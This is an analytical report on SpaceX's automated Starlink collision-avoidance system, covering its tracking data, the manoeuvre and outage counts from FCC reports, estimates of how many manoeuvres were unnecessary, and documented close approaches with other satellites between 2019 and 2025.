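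SpaceX's January 2026 announcement, *Stargaze*, says that nearly 30,000 star trackers detect objects crossing their view about 30 million times a day. Spread evenly over the 47,360 objects that surveillance networks track, this would be more than 600 sightings of each object a day, while conventional sensors observe a typical object only a few times a day. The actual sightings must be spread very unevenly, because the cameras see some objects far better than others. The announcement does not say how small an object Stargaze can detect or how accurate its orbit estimates are, so how much it improves the tracking of small debris is hard to judge.

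Frequent sightings are most useful when another satellite manoeuvres without warning. SpaceX says this happened in late 2025, about five hours before a close approach. Stargaze detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned its own manoeuvre within an hour. A system that depended on the eight-hourly military screening could have missed the change. SpaceX adds that the response might have come too late if a person had needed to approve it, but does not say in its announcement how long approval would have taken.

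SpaceX offers the warnings free to other satellite operators who upload their own ephemerides. Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation* says that the results usually arrive in less than a minute. An operator can submit a path as "definitive", which makes it visible to every user, or as "hypothetical", which keeps it private while the operator tests a possible burn. The covariance is optional, but the platform gives no Pc without it.

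SpaceX shows operators the warnings that Stargaze produces for their satellites, but not the full paths on which the warnings are based. Operators can compare the single prediction in each CDM with other sources, but they cannot check how well Stargaze tracks the object over several days.

More than a dozen operators were already testing the screening platform when SpaceX announced Stargaze, and the company promised to add Stargaze's warnings to it in the spring. SatNews (2026), a trade publication, reports that SpaceX opened the service to outside operators on 25 August. Other companies have begun to build on it. Satcat's *Starlink Integration* explains how the commercial service's customers can send their planned paths to SpaceX for screening. Outside operators can therefore use the platform, but these sources do not show how many rely on it for their decisions.

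### Does Starlink use machine learning to decide?

Hejduk and colleagues describe a loop that predicts a path, compares the risk with a limit and tries another path if necessary. SpaceX's reports to the FCC describe fixed thresholds. Both descriptions fit an automated system that applies rules written by people. None of these documents describes machine learning in Starlink's decision to move a satellite.

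SpaceX's public descriptions of its software are sometimes vaguer. *Progress 2025* credits "more advanced algorithms" with helping satellites avoid poorly tracked objects, and says that improved software lets them get through major solar storms without human intervention. An algorithm can be any set of calculation steps, so neither statement implies that SpaceX fitted the software to data. The review mentions artificial intelligence only in a chatbot for customer support.

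SpaceX could be using machine learning without saying so, plausibly in Stargaze, which has to pick out moving objects in a very large number of camera observations. Machine learning there would affect the estimated orbits, and therefore the Pc, even if the final decision still followed a fixed rule. Some outsiders may know more, since the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA, SpaceX Enter Cooperative Agreement for Automated Collision Avoidance R&D* announces a research agreement under which the US agency would evaluate SpaceX's software.

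### How other constellations compare

SpaceX says it cannot compare its manoeuvre rate with the rest of the industry because few other operators have to report theirs. The most similar documented system is on Starling, a NASA experiment with four small satellites. Starling also plans its manoeuvres on board, using software from the American company Emergent Space Technologies. For a joint experiment with SpaceX, engineers extended this software to use uploaded CDMs in the same way as Starlink does. But Starling is a technology demonstration, and four satellites demand far less of such a system than ten thousand.

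Less information is available about OneWeb. According to SpaceX, OneWeb asked it during the 2021 encounter to turn off Starlink's avoidance system temporarily so that OneWeb could make the manoeuvre. People at the two companies evidently settled that case, but SpaceX's account does not show how much of OneWeb's own decision was automated.

SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither ephemerides nor contact details. The complaint comes from a competitor and doesn't address how those operators decide when to move their satellites. Without shared ephemerides, Starlink's software has to predict those satellites' paths from tracking alone, which affects its own decisions.

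## How often do automated manoeuvres fail or prove unnecessary?

An automated system can leave a satellite exposed to a real collision risk or move it when no collision was coming. Lowering the manoeuvre threshold reduces missed risks but causes more unnecessary manoeuvres. The system needs better data about the other object to reduce both errors at once.

Failed and unnecessary manoeuvres are both hard to identify. Nearly every encounter that the software mishandles still ends in a miss, and after a successful manoeuvre nobody can be sure what would have happened without it. The best public evidence is SpaceX's six-monthly report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which gives the number of Starlink manoeuvres and, more recently, of "outages". Outages include any case in which an anomaly stops a satellite from reducing a collision risk as far as intended, although the two objects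 probably still miss each other.

### What SpaceX has counted

| Period | Threshold | Manoeuvres | Outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2020–May 2021 | 1 in 100,000 | 2,219 | – |
| June–Nov 2021 | 1 in 100,000 | 3,333 | – |
| Dec 2021–May 2022 | 1 in 100,000 | 6,873 | – |
| June–Nov 2022 | 1 in 100,000 | 13,612 | – |
| Dec 2022–May 2023 | 1 in 100,000 | 25,299 | – |
| June–Nov 2023 | 1 in 100,000 | 24,410 | – |
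| Dec 2023–May 2024 | 1 in 1 million | about 50,000 | – |
| June–Nov 2024 | 1 in 1 million | 50,666 | 100 |
| Dec 2024–May 2025 | 3 in 10 million | 144,404 | – |
| June–Nov 2025 | 3 in 10 million | 148,696 | – |
| Dec 2025–May 2026 | 3 in 10 million | 207,152 | 22 |

Only two of these periods have an outage count. SpaceX's July and December 2022 reports have no section on outages because the FCC did not yet ask about them. Press accounts of later reports focus on the manoeuvres. Altagrove's *SpaceX: 148,696 Starlink collision maneuvers in 6 months ending Nov 30*, for example, covers other operators' poor data but gives no outage count.

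The manoeuvre counts are more complete, although the one for the second half of 2021 comes from subtraction. Universe Magazine's *Starlink satellites performed 26 thousand avoidance maneuvers* gives a total of 26,037 for the two years to November 2022, and subtracting the counts for the other half-years leaves 3,333. O'Callaghan's *SpaceX's Starlink dodged 300,000 satellite collisions in 2025* (2026) gives about 300,000 for 2025, which matches the sum of the counts in the two reports for December 2024 to November 2025.

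SpaceX said in 2021 that its number of collision-avoidance manoeuvres reflected its own strict standard more than the hazards in orbit, according to de Selding's *SpaceX: We performed 2,219 Starlink collision-avoidance maneuvers*. It has since lowered its threshold for manoeuvring twice, so an increase in the manoeuvre column doesn't necessarily mean that the danger has grown.

SpaceX's first reduction of the threshold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, fairly clearly doubled the number of manoeuvres. The number had hardly changed from late 2022 to late 2023, although the fleet was growing. Hugh Lewis, a British professor who studies space sustainability, estimated that without the reduction there would again have been about 25,000 manoeuvres. In *SpaceX Starlink satellites made 50,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the past 6 months* (Pultarova, 2024), he said that high solar activity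 was probably offsetting the fleet's growth. An active Sun thickens the upper atmosphere, which drags debris out of Starlink's orbits.

The jump from 50,666 to 144,404 is harder to interpret. SpaceX lowered its threshold again in that period, as de Selding notes in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, and the two figures may also cover different satellites. The covering letter for the earlier report, which SpaceX filed in December 2024, describes it as a report on "Gen 2", the second-generation satellites. This is consistent with the average SpaceX gave of 35 manoeuvres per satellite per year, which implies about 2,900 satellites, when some 7,000 were in orbit.

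Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) splits the 144,404 manoeuvres into 59,414 by first-generation satellites and 84,990 by second-generation satellites. If the earlier report left out the first generation, second-generation manoeuvres rose by 68 per cent, much less than the near tripling in the reported totals.

### Why some manoeuvres failed

SpaceX gives a cause for every outage in both periods, but the categories differ slightly, so the comparison is rough. The 2024 causes come from the trade publication Space Intel Report (January 2025), and the 2026 causes come from SpaceX's latest report.

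| Cause | June–Nov 2024 | Dec 2025–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Late or inconsistent predictions for objects that do not manoeuvre | 47 | 12 |
| Severe geomagnetic storms | 25 | 0 |
| Other satellites' late manoeuvres, or poor or missing ephemerides | 18 | 2 |
| Newly launched satellites | 3 | 5 |
| Space-Track.org interruptions | 0 | 3 |
| Degraded Starlink hardware | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 22 |

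In 93 of the 100 cases from 2024, a conjunction data message (CDM) arrived too late for the satellite to complete its manoeuvre. This can happen even when the object has been in the catalogue for years. If the object's predicted path shifts with each new set of observations, the probability of collision (Pc) may stay below the threshold until a few hours before the encounter and then jump. That can leave too little time for Starlink's weak thrusters to move the satellite clear. During a geomagnetic storm, air drag changes so quickly that many predictions shift at once.

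One object, RBSP A, caused five of the 22 outages in the latest report. It has an elongated orbit and long booms, and is poorly tracked. The orbit and booms probably make its path harder to predict, since the drag on such a shape can change as it turns. Better observations of it might have prevented nearly a quarter of the reported outages.

Working satellites can be just as unpredictable if their operators share poor data or none. In the latest report, one outage involved a Russian satellite that manoeuvred without a published ephemeris. Another involved HydroGNSS-2, whose operator published an ephemeris that was too inaccurate for Starlink to respond properly.

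Some failures came from problems delivering the warning. In late 2024, the supply of CDMs from Space-Track.org failed three times, for between 9 and 24 hours, and a fault in SpaceX's ground services lasted 17 hours. SpaceX used warnings from other sources during these gaps, including the commercial radar company LeoLabs, and none of the 100 individual outages is listed as a delivery problem. A second data supplier helps but does not always protect a satellite, as the three cases from the latest period show.

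SpaceX attributes none of the 122 outages to an error in the decision rule. Almost all of them resulted from missing, late or wrong information, and a person given the same information at the same time would have had no better chance to act. However, SpaceX chose the categories. When software relies on a poor ephemeris, SpaceX records only the poor ephemeris as the cause, although the decision to rely on it is also partly at fault.

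### The gap between launch and screening

Five of the 22 outages involved satellites that had only just reached orbit. Screening before a launch checks the planned flight for possible collisions, but covers only a limited time. The 19th Space Defense Squadron then has to catalogue the new satellites before it can screen them against the others. SpaceX says the length of this gap in screening depends on how many satellites a rocket releases and how closely they follow one another.

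Until a newly launched satellite is added to its list, a Starlink satellite may not move to avoid it, even with a working thruster, correct software and a low threshold for manoeuvring. The danger is greatest when a rocket releases its satellites directly into orbits that Starlink already uses.

Operators can shorten the gap. SpaceX arranges temporary catalogue numbers before a launch and uploads an ephemeris for each satellite soon afterwards. Even then, getting the first positions from the satellites takes several hours, and the files must wait for the next round of screening. SpaceX also releases its satellites at an average height of around 300 kilometres, where there is little other traffic, so they can be catalogued and checked before they climb.

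SpaceX complains that many other operators do not prepare in this way. Three of the five outages came from a single Chinese launch, of CAS Space's Kinetica 1 rocket on 10 December 2025. That launch also led to the close approach described in the next section. The other two involved satellites from separate launches of Electron, a small rocket. Outages from other causes have become less common, but this cause accounted for three of the 100 outages in 2024 and five of the 22 in the latest report.

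### Has the failure rate improved?

The latest report lists one outage for every 9,400 manoeuvres, compared with one for every 507 in late 2024. This ratio has risen 18-fold, but it is a poor measure of reliability. When SpaceX lowers its threshold for manoeuvring, its satellites make more manoeuvres for low-risk encounters, so the number of manoeuvres per outage can rise even if the satellites handle dangerous encounters no better than before.

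Counting outages per satellite removes most of this effect. It also allows a like-for-like comparison if the 2024 report covered only the second generation. SpaceX reports that its second-generation satellites made 142,015 manoeuvres in the latest six-month period, an average of 46 per satellite per year, which implies about 6,200 satellites. They had 16 outages, or one for every 390 satellites, compared with one for every 29 in late 2024. By this measure, the rate fell to about a thirteenth of its late-2024 level.

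Even if the 2024 report covered the whole fleet, the outage rate fell sixfold, from one for every 70 satellites to one for every 445. The change in threshold cannot explain this drop, because the average second-generation satellite made only about 30 per cent more manoeuvres than before.

The decline doesn't show that the avoidance software improved. A quarter of the 2024 outages happened during severe storms, and SpaceX lists none from storms in the latest period. Without those 25 cases, the second-generation rate still falls to a tenth of its earlier level. Better tracking may have helped. The lower threshold may also have helped, by making satellites move before a late change in the data left them too little time. SpaceX may also have changed what it counts. The outage counts for 2025 would show whether the decline was steady or 2024 was unusually bad.

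No outside body publishes a check of these figures, and other operators offer little data to compare them with. The count may also miss failures, because an encounter counts as neither a manoeuvre nor an outage if the system never receives a warning about it and nobody reconstructs it later.

It is also unclear whether the outage count includes satellites that have stopped working. SpaceX lost contact with Starlink-34343 on 29 March 2026 and says it can no longer control the satellite's orientation to avoid collisions. The satellite could not respond to any warning after that, but a failed satellite is not the stated cause of any of the 22 outages. SpaceX reports such losses under disposal failures.

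### How many manoeuvres were unnecessary?

If a satellite moves when the probability of collision (Pc) is exactly 3 in 10 million, and the Pc is correct, only about one such manoeuvre in 3.3 million would have been needed to avoid a collision. At NASA's threshold of 1 in 10,000, one manoeuvre in 10,000 would have been needed.

These figures describe encounters at the threshold. Most manoeuvres respond to a higher Pc, so the average one is needed more often. The small-disc approximation gives a rough idea of how often. If the hard-body radius is 10 metres and the combined uncertainty σ is about 700 metres, the tenfold cut in the threshold doubles the number of manoeuvres, as Lewis estimated for early 2024.

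| Threshold | Satellite moves if the predicted miss is below | Relative number of manoeuvres | Share of direct hits caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,500 m | 1 | 90% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,150 m | 2 | 99% |
| 3 in 10 million | 2,400 m | 2.5 | 99.7% |

At the present threshold, the satellite moves for every object it expects to pass within 2,400 metres, but only an object that would pass within 10 metres can hit it. If the objects are spread evenly over the area, about one manoeuvre in 58,000 is needed, or (10/2,400)². Starlink made 355,848 manoeuvres in the year to May 2026. If the same share applies to all of them, about six prevented a collision and the rest were unnecessary.

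The estimate of six collisions a year is probably too high, because the calculation treats the satellite and the other object as filling a sphere, much of which is empty. Also, if Starlink satellites would hit six tracked objects a year without avoidance manoeuvres, untracked objects, which NASA estimates are about five times as numerous, should be disabling them quite often. But SpaceX lists only four satellites that lost the ability to manoeuvre between late March and mid-June 2026, and it suspects faulty hardware in each case. Still, the estimate shows that a system can be wrong about almost every encounter and still be useful.

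The latest cut in the threshold is harder to justify than the one before. In the example, cutting it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million catches another 9 per cent of direct hits, while cutting it further to 3 in 10 million catches only 0.7 per cent more. The latest cut accounts for about a fifth of the manoeuvres, or 74,000 a year, and prevents roughly one collision every 23 years. Depending on the undisclosed cost of a manoeuvre, this could still be worthwhile for SpaceX, because a collision can scatter debris through the orbits that its whole fleet uses.

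Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, considers unnecessary manoeuvres a serious problem. He told Space.com, in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, that satellites are often "dodging ghosts", which burns fuel and shortens their working lives. He is right that nearly all the manoeuvres are unnecessary, but they do not seem close to exhausting Starlink's propellant. Universe Magazine reports that first-generation satellites carry enough for about 350 avoidance manoeuvres. At the present average of 36 a year per satellite, that would last almost ten years, while Altagrove puts a Starlink satellite's expected life at five. The average would have to reach 70 a year for the propellant to run out in five years.

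Avoidance manoeuvres also cause problems for other operators. Pultarova's 2024 article cites a study by COMSPOC, an American space-tracking company, which found that each manoeuvre upsets forecasts of the satellite's path for several days. The actual position can differ from the forecast by up to 40 kilometres. A second-generation satellite makes 46 manoeuvres a year, or about one every eight days, so a forecast that ignores them may be wrong for much of the time. SpaceX publishes its planned burns, which should help operators who use its ephemerides, but not those who rely only on radar tracking.

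The ten objects that caused the most Starlink manoeuvres in the latest period are all satellites, and together they caused 13,541, or 6.5 per cent of the total. One Chinese satellite, Tiantie Keji, caused 1,809, about ten a day. Another, Honghu-2, caused 1,740, up from 1,143 in the previous period. SpaceX doesn't say how accurately the operators of these satellites share their planned paths. If poor data are part of the reason for the manoeuvres, better data from a few operators could prevent thousands of unnecessary ones without making any satellite less safe.

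### Do tiny risks add up?

A manoeuvre reduces the chance of a collision but rarely removes it. Lewis argues that the remaining risks are becoming significant because there are so many. In Pultarova's 2026 article, he estimates the probability of collision after a typical manoeuvre at about one in a million, which is negligible for a single encounter. Over a million such manoeuvres, the expected number of collisions is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent if the encounters are independent.

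Lewis expects Starlink's total number of manoeuvres to reach a million as early as June 2027. The counts since December 2020 add up to about 677,000 by the end of May 2026, and at the latest rate they would pass a million in spring 2027. He also says the fleet may make more than a million manoeuvres a year by 2030. Such forecasts are uncertain. In 2024 he predicted 80,000 manoeuvres per half-year by 2027, but SpaceX passed that figure by May 2025, after again lowering its threshold for manoeuvring.

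His reasoning is correct, but a remaining risk of one in a million would trigger another manoeuvre under SpaceX's present rule. If the system works as intended, each manoeuvre leaves at most 3 in 10 million. For the year to May 2026, this gives an upper limit of:

355,848 × 0.0000003 ≈ 0.11 expected collisions

At that rate there would be one collision in a little over nine years. The true rate is lower if manoeuvres reduce the Pc well below the threshold. If every encounter started at the threshold and a manoeuvre cut its Pc by a factor of thirty, the reduction that NASA aims for, the annual sum would be about 0.004, or one collision in 280 years. Outsiders cannot tell where the fleet lies between these values without SpaceX's target for the Pc remaining after a manoeuvre. At a million manoeuvres a year, the upper limit would rise to 0.3, or one collision every three or four years. Lewis's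 warning would then matter even with the lower threshold.

The sum covers only the encounters in which a satellite moved and the manoeuvre worked, and leaves out the far more numerous conjunctions that stayed below the threshold. In the example with a σ of 700 metres, those conjunctions include 0.3 per cent of the direct hits, which would add about 0.02 collisions a year. Poorly tracked objects could add much more because of dilution. The FCC asks SpaceX how many conjunctions it identified, which would help outsiders estimate this risk, but SpaceX answers with only the number of manoeuvres.

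Outages could matter a lot even though there are few of them. SpaceX does not state the collision probability (Pc) in any of the 22 cases. Together they would add about 0.002 expected collisions if the Pc was 1 in 10,000 each time, but 0.22 if it was 1 in 100, which is twice the upper limit for all the successful manoeuvres of an entire year. To judge how safe the system is, the FCC would need to know how dangerous each failure was as well as how many there were.

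The sum also leaves out collisions with untracked debris and collisions involving Starlink satellites that can no longer manoeuvre. SpaceX estimates that one such satellite, which failed in June 2026 at a height of about 460 kilometres, will take almost ten months to fall out of orbit, and until then only other satellites can manoeuvre to avoid a collision with it.

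## What went wrong in the best-documented close approaches?

SpaceX's reports give a cause for each outage but leave out the hours before it, including who knew about the conjunction, who contacted whom, and what the software was about to do. Such details mostly come out when operators argue in public. Five disputes between 2019 and 2025, all involving SpaceX, are at least partly documented, and none ended in a collision. The sample is skewed because debris has no operator to complain and encounters that go smoothly rarely make the news.

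### ESA's Aeolus and Starlink 44, September 2019

Aeolus was a European satellite that measured winds from a very low orbit. SpaceX launched its first 60 Starlink satellites in May 2019 and then lowered two of them to test their propulsion. The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night* reports that this brought Starlink 44 down to around 310 kilometres, close to Aeolus.

About a week ahead, American tracking data suggested that ESA's Aeolus and a SpaceX satellite might collide at 11:02 UTC on Monday, 2 September. ESA contacted SpaceX on the Wednesday before and learned within a day that SpaceX did not plan to act (ESA, 2019). At that stage, SpaceX put the probability of collision (Pc) at 1 in 50,000. The Pc rose above ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 on Thursday evening and was around 1 in 1,000 by Sunday. ESA then sent Aeolus commands to raise its orbit by 350 metres.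 The satellite fired its thrusters three times between 10:14 and 10:18 on Monday, half an orbit before the encounter, and contacted the ground again about half an hour after the encounter.

SpaceX did not respond to the rising risk because its operator did not know about it. In a statement printed in ROOM (2019), the company said "a bug in our on-call paging system" kept the operator from seeing the later messages. By then the US Air Force put the Pc at 1.69 in 1,000. David Goldstein of SpaceX told a conference later that month that the long American holiday weekend had also contributed.

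The paging system only alerts people. Starlink's collision-avoidance software played no part, because SpaceX then used it only on satellites in their working orbits and had disabled it on this one. According to The Space Review, one news report claimed that SpaceX had "refused" to move, and Seradata's *ESA moves its Aeolus spacecraft in "game of chicken"* (2019) described two satellites each waiting for the other to move. ESA said that nobody was at fault. It had found SpaceX's early answer useful, because it could plan its own burn knowing that Starlink 44 would stay on its predicted path. But in April 2021 Rolf Densing, ESA's director of operations, called the encounter a close call in which coordination "did not work very well", though he praised SpaceX's cooperation since then.

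Outsiders could not have confirmed the danger from public orbital data. SOCRATES, a free service that uses these data to predict close approaches, gave a miss distance of about four kilometres and a collision probability below one in a million, according to Science Spies' *ESA spacecraft dodges potential collision with Starlink satellite* (2019). Public orbits are less accurate than the data operators receive, so this doesn't refute ESA's figure.

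Automatic avoidance would probably have moved Starlink 44 without anyone reading a message. By 2021 SpaceX's threshold for a manoeuvre was a collision probability of 1 in 100,000, and even Wednesday's probability was twice that. But ESA was preparing its own burn, so both satellites could have moved at once. Gizmodo Australia reports that ESA told SpaceX about its plan. The software would have needed the planned burn in an orbit file, not just in a message to SpaceX's staff.

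### OneWeb-0178 and Starlink-1546, April 2021

OneWeb launched 36 satellites on 25 March 2021. One of them, OneWeb-0178, was climbing to its working orbit when the US military began warning of a close approach to Starlink-1546, which was at an altitude of about 450 kilometres. According to SpaceNews, OneWeb told reporters that the 30 March forecast gave a miss distance of about 60 metres and a 1.3 per cent probability of collision. The rest of this timeline comes from a letter SpaceX sent to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on 20 April.

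| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March | Forecast of a 60-metre miss on 3 April |
| 1 April, 18:26 | OneWeb emails SpaceX, which replies within minutes that its satellite can manoeuvre |
| 2 April, 12:20 | OneWeb asks for details; SpaceX explains its threshold of 1 in 100,000 and says its satellites move about 12 hours before closest approach |
| 2 April, 17:30 | In a first call, SpaceX offers to move its satellite manually, and both sides agree to wait for new data |
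| 2 April, 19:15 | In a second call, OneWeb decides to move, and SpaceX switches off automatic avoidance on Starlink-1546 |
| 2 April, 22:50 | OneWeb sends its plan and the ephemerides that the US military has screened |
| 3 April, 11:27 | OneWeb-0178 manoeuvres |

SpaceX and OneWeb agree that SpaceX switched the avoidance system off, but they disagree about why. Chris McLaughlin, OneWeb's head of government affairs, first told The Verge that SpaceX had done it so that OneWeb's satellite could manoeuvre safely. He later told the *Wall Street Journal* that SpaceX had said it could do nothing to avoid a collision, so it had switched the system off. In its letter, SpaceX called this demonstrably inaccurate and said that Starlink-1546 could manoeuvre, the avoidance system was working normally, and OneWeb had asked SpaceX to turn it off.

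SpaceX also told the FCC that OneWeb had offered to retract its statements. OneWeb denied this in a letter the next day and said that it "stands by its story as reported to the press". OneWeb's position is therefore unclear, because McLaughlin gave two versions and only the first is compatible with SpaceX's. In the passages that SpaceNews quotes, OneWeb does not deny asking for the switch-off. SpaceX's chronology is detailed and plausible, but it is one party's record of two phone calls. Both companies also had a commercial interest in how the FCC saw the episode, because SpaceX was asking for permission to operate 2,825 more satellites in lower orbits and OneWeb opposed the request.

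The risk of collision was probably much lower than 1.3 per cent. SpaceX says that OneWeb acknowledged on the first call that its ephemerides understated their uncertainty. In the small-disc approximation, with a hard-body radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss of 60 metres, a combined uncertainty σ of 40 metres gives a collision probability (Pc) of about 1 in 100. If σ is actually 500 metres, the Pc is only 2 in 10,000. SpaceX therefore discounted the warnings based on OneWeb's files. The conjunction data messages (CDMs) that it considered valid gave a Pc between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, still above its own threshold.

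SpaceX wrote in its letter that the satellites passed 1,120 metres apart, with a final Pc below 1 in 100 million million million. These figures prove less than they seem to, because they describe the encounter after OneWeb had moved its satellite. A CDM that arrived after OneWeb had planned the burn, but before it carried it out, is better evidence because it already put the Pc below the usual thresholds. But OneWeb had also submitted its planned path for screening by then, and SpaceX doesn't say whether the later CDMs took the burn into account.

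SpaceX wanted to wait for better data and its satellite had time to do so, but OneWeb's satellites needed longer to plan a manoeuvre. OneWeb-0178 moved at 11:27 on 3 April, so the closest approach must have come later than that, and Starlink's software would not have been due to act until about 23:30 on 2 April at the earliest. At the second call, more than four hours before that, nobody could tell OneWeb what the software would do. OneWeb had to either rely on whatever the software later decided or make its own decision.

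McLaughlin raised this problem when he told reporters that an automated system is not sufficient because the other operator "won't understand what yours is trying to do", as The Independent's *Elon Musk's SpaceX 'close call' crash suddenly becomes much more mysterious* reports. SpaceX had told OneWeb the threshold for a manoeuvre, the usual timing and the usual type of burn, which answered part of his complaint. In March 2020, the two companies had also discussed a conjunction between two other satellites and left it to Starlink's software, which moved the Starlink satellite.

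SpaceX's letter uses the phrase "AI-powered" for the avoidance system when it summarises McLaughlin's remarks, but the rule it explains is a fixed threshold.

### China's space station and two Starlink satellites, 2021

In a December 2021 note to the United Nations, China's Permanent Mission complained that Starlink satellites had twice come dangerously close to the country's new space station. The note, *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities* (2021), says that the station moved out of the way on 1 July and 21 October, but gives no miss distance or collision probability for either case. Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks satellites, reconstructed the encounters from public orbital data, and The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) reprints his findings.

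The July encounter involved Starlink-1095, which SpaceX had lowered from about 555 kilometres to 382 for disposal. The station was at about 390. By McDowell's account, Chinese controllers commanded the station to move at 09:50 UTC, three and a half hours before a pass that would otherwise have been within about a kilometre. The Starlink satellite seems to have made a small avoidance burn at around the same time, apparently without any contact between the operators. If so, neither side knew about the other's move, and it was a matter of chance whether the two burns helped or cancelled each other out.

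In October, Starlink-2305 was climbing through the station's altitude. McDowell calculates that it would have passed within a kilometre of the station at about 22:00 UTC. The station moved at 03:16, almost 19 hours earlier, and the Starlink satellite does not appear to have made any avoidance burn. China said in its note that the satellite was manoeuvring continuously and that its "manoeuvre strategy was unknown", so China could hardly estimate the error in its own prediction.

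An article in The Space Review raised the question of why Starlink-2305 did not move. The timing suggests a harmless explanation. SpaceX had told OneWeb that Starlink satellites maneuvered about 12 hours before closest approach, and by then the station had been on its new orbit for almost seven hours. If the tracking data showed the change, the software no longer had a collision risk to respond to. SpaceX may also have calculated a collision probability below its threshold, or the system may have failed. SpaceX's records would show which explanation is correct, but they are not public.

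The United States replied in January 2022 through its Permanent Mission to the United Nations. *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022* (2022) says that US Space Command had not found a high probability of collision in either case. The approaches did not meet its emergency criteria, so it sent no urgent warning. The note does not give the criteria. SpaceX's letter about OneWeb describes the alerts that the US military was sending operators in 2021. These required a closest approach within 72 hours, a collision probability above 1 in 10,000 and a miss distance under one kilometre.

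If the same conditions applied to the station, both governments could be right about the facts. With a combined radius of 20 metres and a predicted miss of one kilometre, the approximation gives a Pc above 1 in 10,000 only if σ is between about 480 and 1,180 metres. A satellite that thrusts continuously is hard to predict, so σ could easily have been larger than that, in which case dilution would have kept the Pc below the alert level. The American screening would then have shown no emergency, while the Chinese controllers saw a satellite that might pass within a kilometre of their crew and could not predict its path.

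NASA protects its own astronauts with a wider margin. It draws an imaginary box of about 4 by 50 by 50 kilometres around the International Space Station and considers a manoeuvre if an object will pass close enough for concern and the tracking is accurate enough. A predicted pass within a kilometre falls well inside that box. A Space Command spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had no separate criteria for human spaceflight. Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, objected that the United States could not set an emergency threshold for everyone else. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, an American group that studies space policy, agreed on that point.

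The two governments also contradict each other about whether China tried to make contact. Zhao said Chinese authorities emailed the American side several times "after the incidents" and got no reply. The State Department said it had no record of any attempt to reach Space Command, SpaceX or anyone else in the United States. Either way, emails sent after the incidents could not have prevented either manoeuvre.

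SpaceX's planned path for Starlink-2305 may also have been available to other operators without reaching the controllers of China's station. Bill Gerstenmaier of SpaceX said in November 2021 that the company checked for approaches to the station and passed the results to the State Department, "but I don't know what happens after". In April 2021, SpaceX had told the FCC that it gave its ephemerides and covariances to the US military for all operators to access. Operators get access through Space-Track.org, and in February 2022 the State Department was still urging China to register for an account. China began publishing the station's basic orbital data daily that month.

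### A satellite from Kinetica 1 and STARLINK-6079, December 2025

On 10 December 2025, the Guangzhou company CAS Space launched nine satellites on a Kinetica 1 rocket. Two days later, one of them passed STARLINK-6079 at an altitude of 560 kilometres. *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says* quotes Michael Nicolls, vice president of Starlink engineering, who put the distance at 200 metres and said that, as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with satellites already in orbit.

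CAS Space first replied that it uses a ground-based tracking system to select all its launch windows, according to Behind the Black's *China launches recoverable capsule* (2025). It later added that the approach happened nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, according to Starlust's *SpaceX explains what caused the Starlink–Chinese satellite near-collision last week*. McDowell confirms in Jonathan's Space Report that launch screening usually covers less than two days. CAS Space may well have screened its launch properly, and Nicolls may still be right that nobody checked where the satellites would be on the third day.

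The 200-metre figure comes from SpaceX, and outsiders had trouble even identifying the other satellite. An early summary by Particle.news, *Starlink Says Chinese Payload Passed 200 Meters From Its Satellite*, cites public tracking of object 67001 and a close pass at 06:42 UTC (1:42 a.m. Eastern time). In his report, McDowell instead names object 66993, possibly the Emirati satellite UAE-813, and puts the approach at about 03:30 UTC. He adds that American tracking data were not available in time.

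SlashGear's *Starlink Lowers Over 4,000 Satellites Following Near-Miss With China*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Chinese scientists say the orbital data appeared "just under 14 minutes before the close approach". If that is correct, neither a person nor a machine could have done much. The avoidance burn in SpaceX's sample file from 2026 lasts more than 16 minutes, and a burn usually needs another half orbit, about 48 minutes at this height, to take full effect.

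The encounter was less dangerous than some headlines suggested. With a predicted miss of 200 metres and a hard-body radius of 10 metres, as in the earlier example, the Pc could have been at most about 9 in 10,000, which is still nine times NASA's threshold. SpaceX later attributed three outages to the same launch but did not say whether STARLINK-6079 was among the affected satellites.

Chinese satellites that fly through Starlink's orbits also provide the best argument for automation. Oltrogge, an analyst quoted in Payload, says these incursions "would be unmanageable were it not for automation and frequent avoidance maneuvers". But automation can only avoid satellites that someone has already tracked. On 1 January 2026, Nicolls announced that SpaceX would lower about 4,400 satellites from around 550 kilometres to 480 during the year to make the constellation safer.

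### Astroscale's disputed manoeuvre, 2025

According to O'Callaghan, SpaceX and Astroscale, a Japanese company that develops spacecraft for removing debris, disagree about whether there was any warning of a 2025 manoeuvre by an Astroscale spacecraft. SpaceX called the manoeuvre unannounced, while Astroscale says it had shared its plan.

Both companies could be telling the truth as they saw it. An operator can upload an ephemeris too late for a screening round, or send its plan to one service while the other company relies on another. In either case, the Starlink satellite would not account for the plan. Records of when Astroscale submitted its file and when SpaceX's system received it would settle most of the disagreement.

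### Which cases did automation make worse?

| Encounter | Main cause | Effect of automatic avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Aeolus, 2019 | Fault in SpaceX's paging system, so staff missed messages | Switched off; would probably have helped |
| OneWeb, 2021 | Understated uncertainty, and different planning times | Made coordination harder |
| Chinese station, July 2021 | No contact between operators | Cannot be decided |
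| Chinese station, October 2021 | No contact, and a path that China could not predict | Cannot be decided |
| Kinetica 1, 2025 | Orbital data came too late | Little or none |
| Astroscale, 2025 | Disputed: plan not shared, or not received | Cannot be decided |

The OneWeb case is the only one in which automation clearly made matters worse, though it probably did not raise the risk of a collision. It led to a public row and a manoeuvre that may have been unnecessary. A human team at SpaceX that waited until 12 hours before each encounter to decide whether to move would have caused OneWeb the same difficulty. But a human team can promise early on not to move, which SpaceX could do only by switching the software off.

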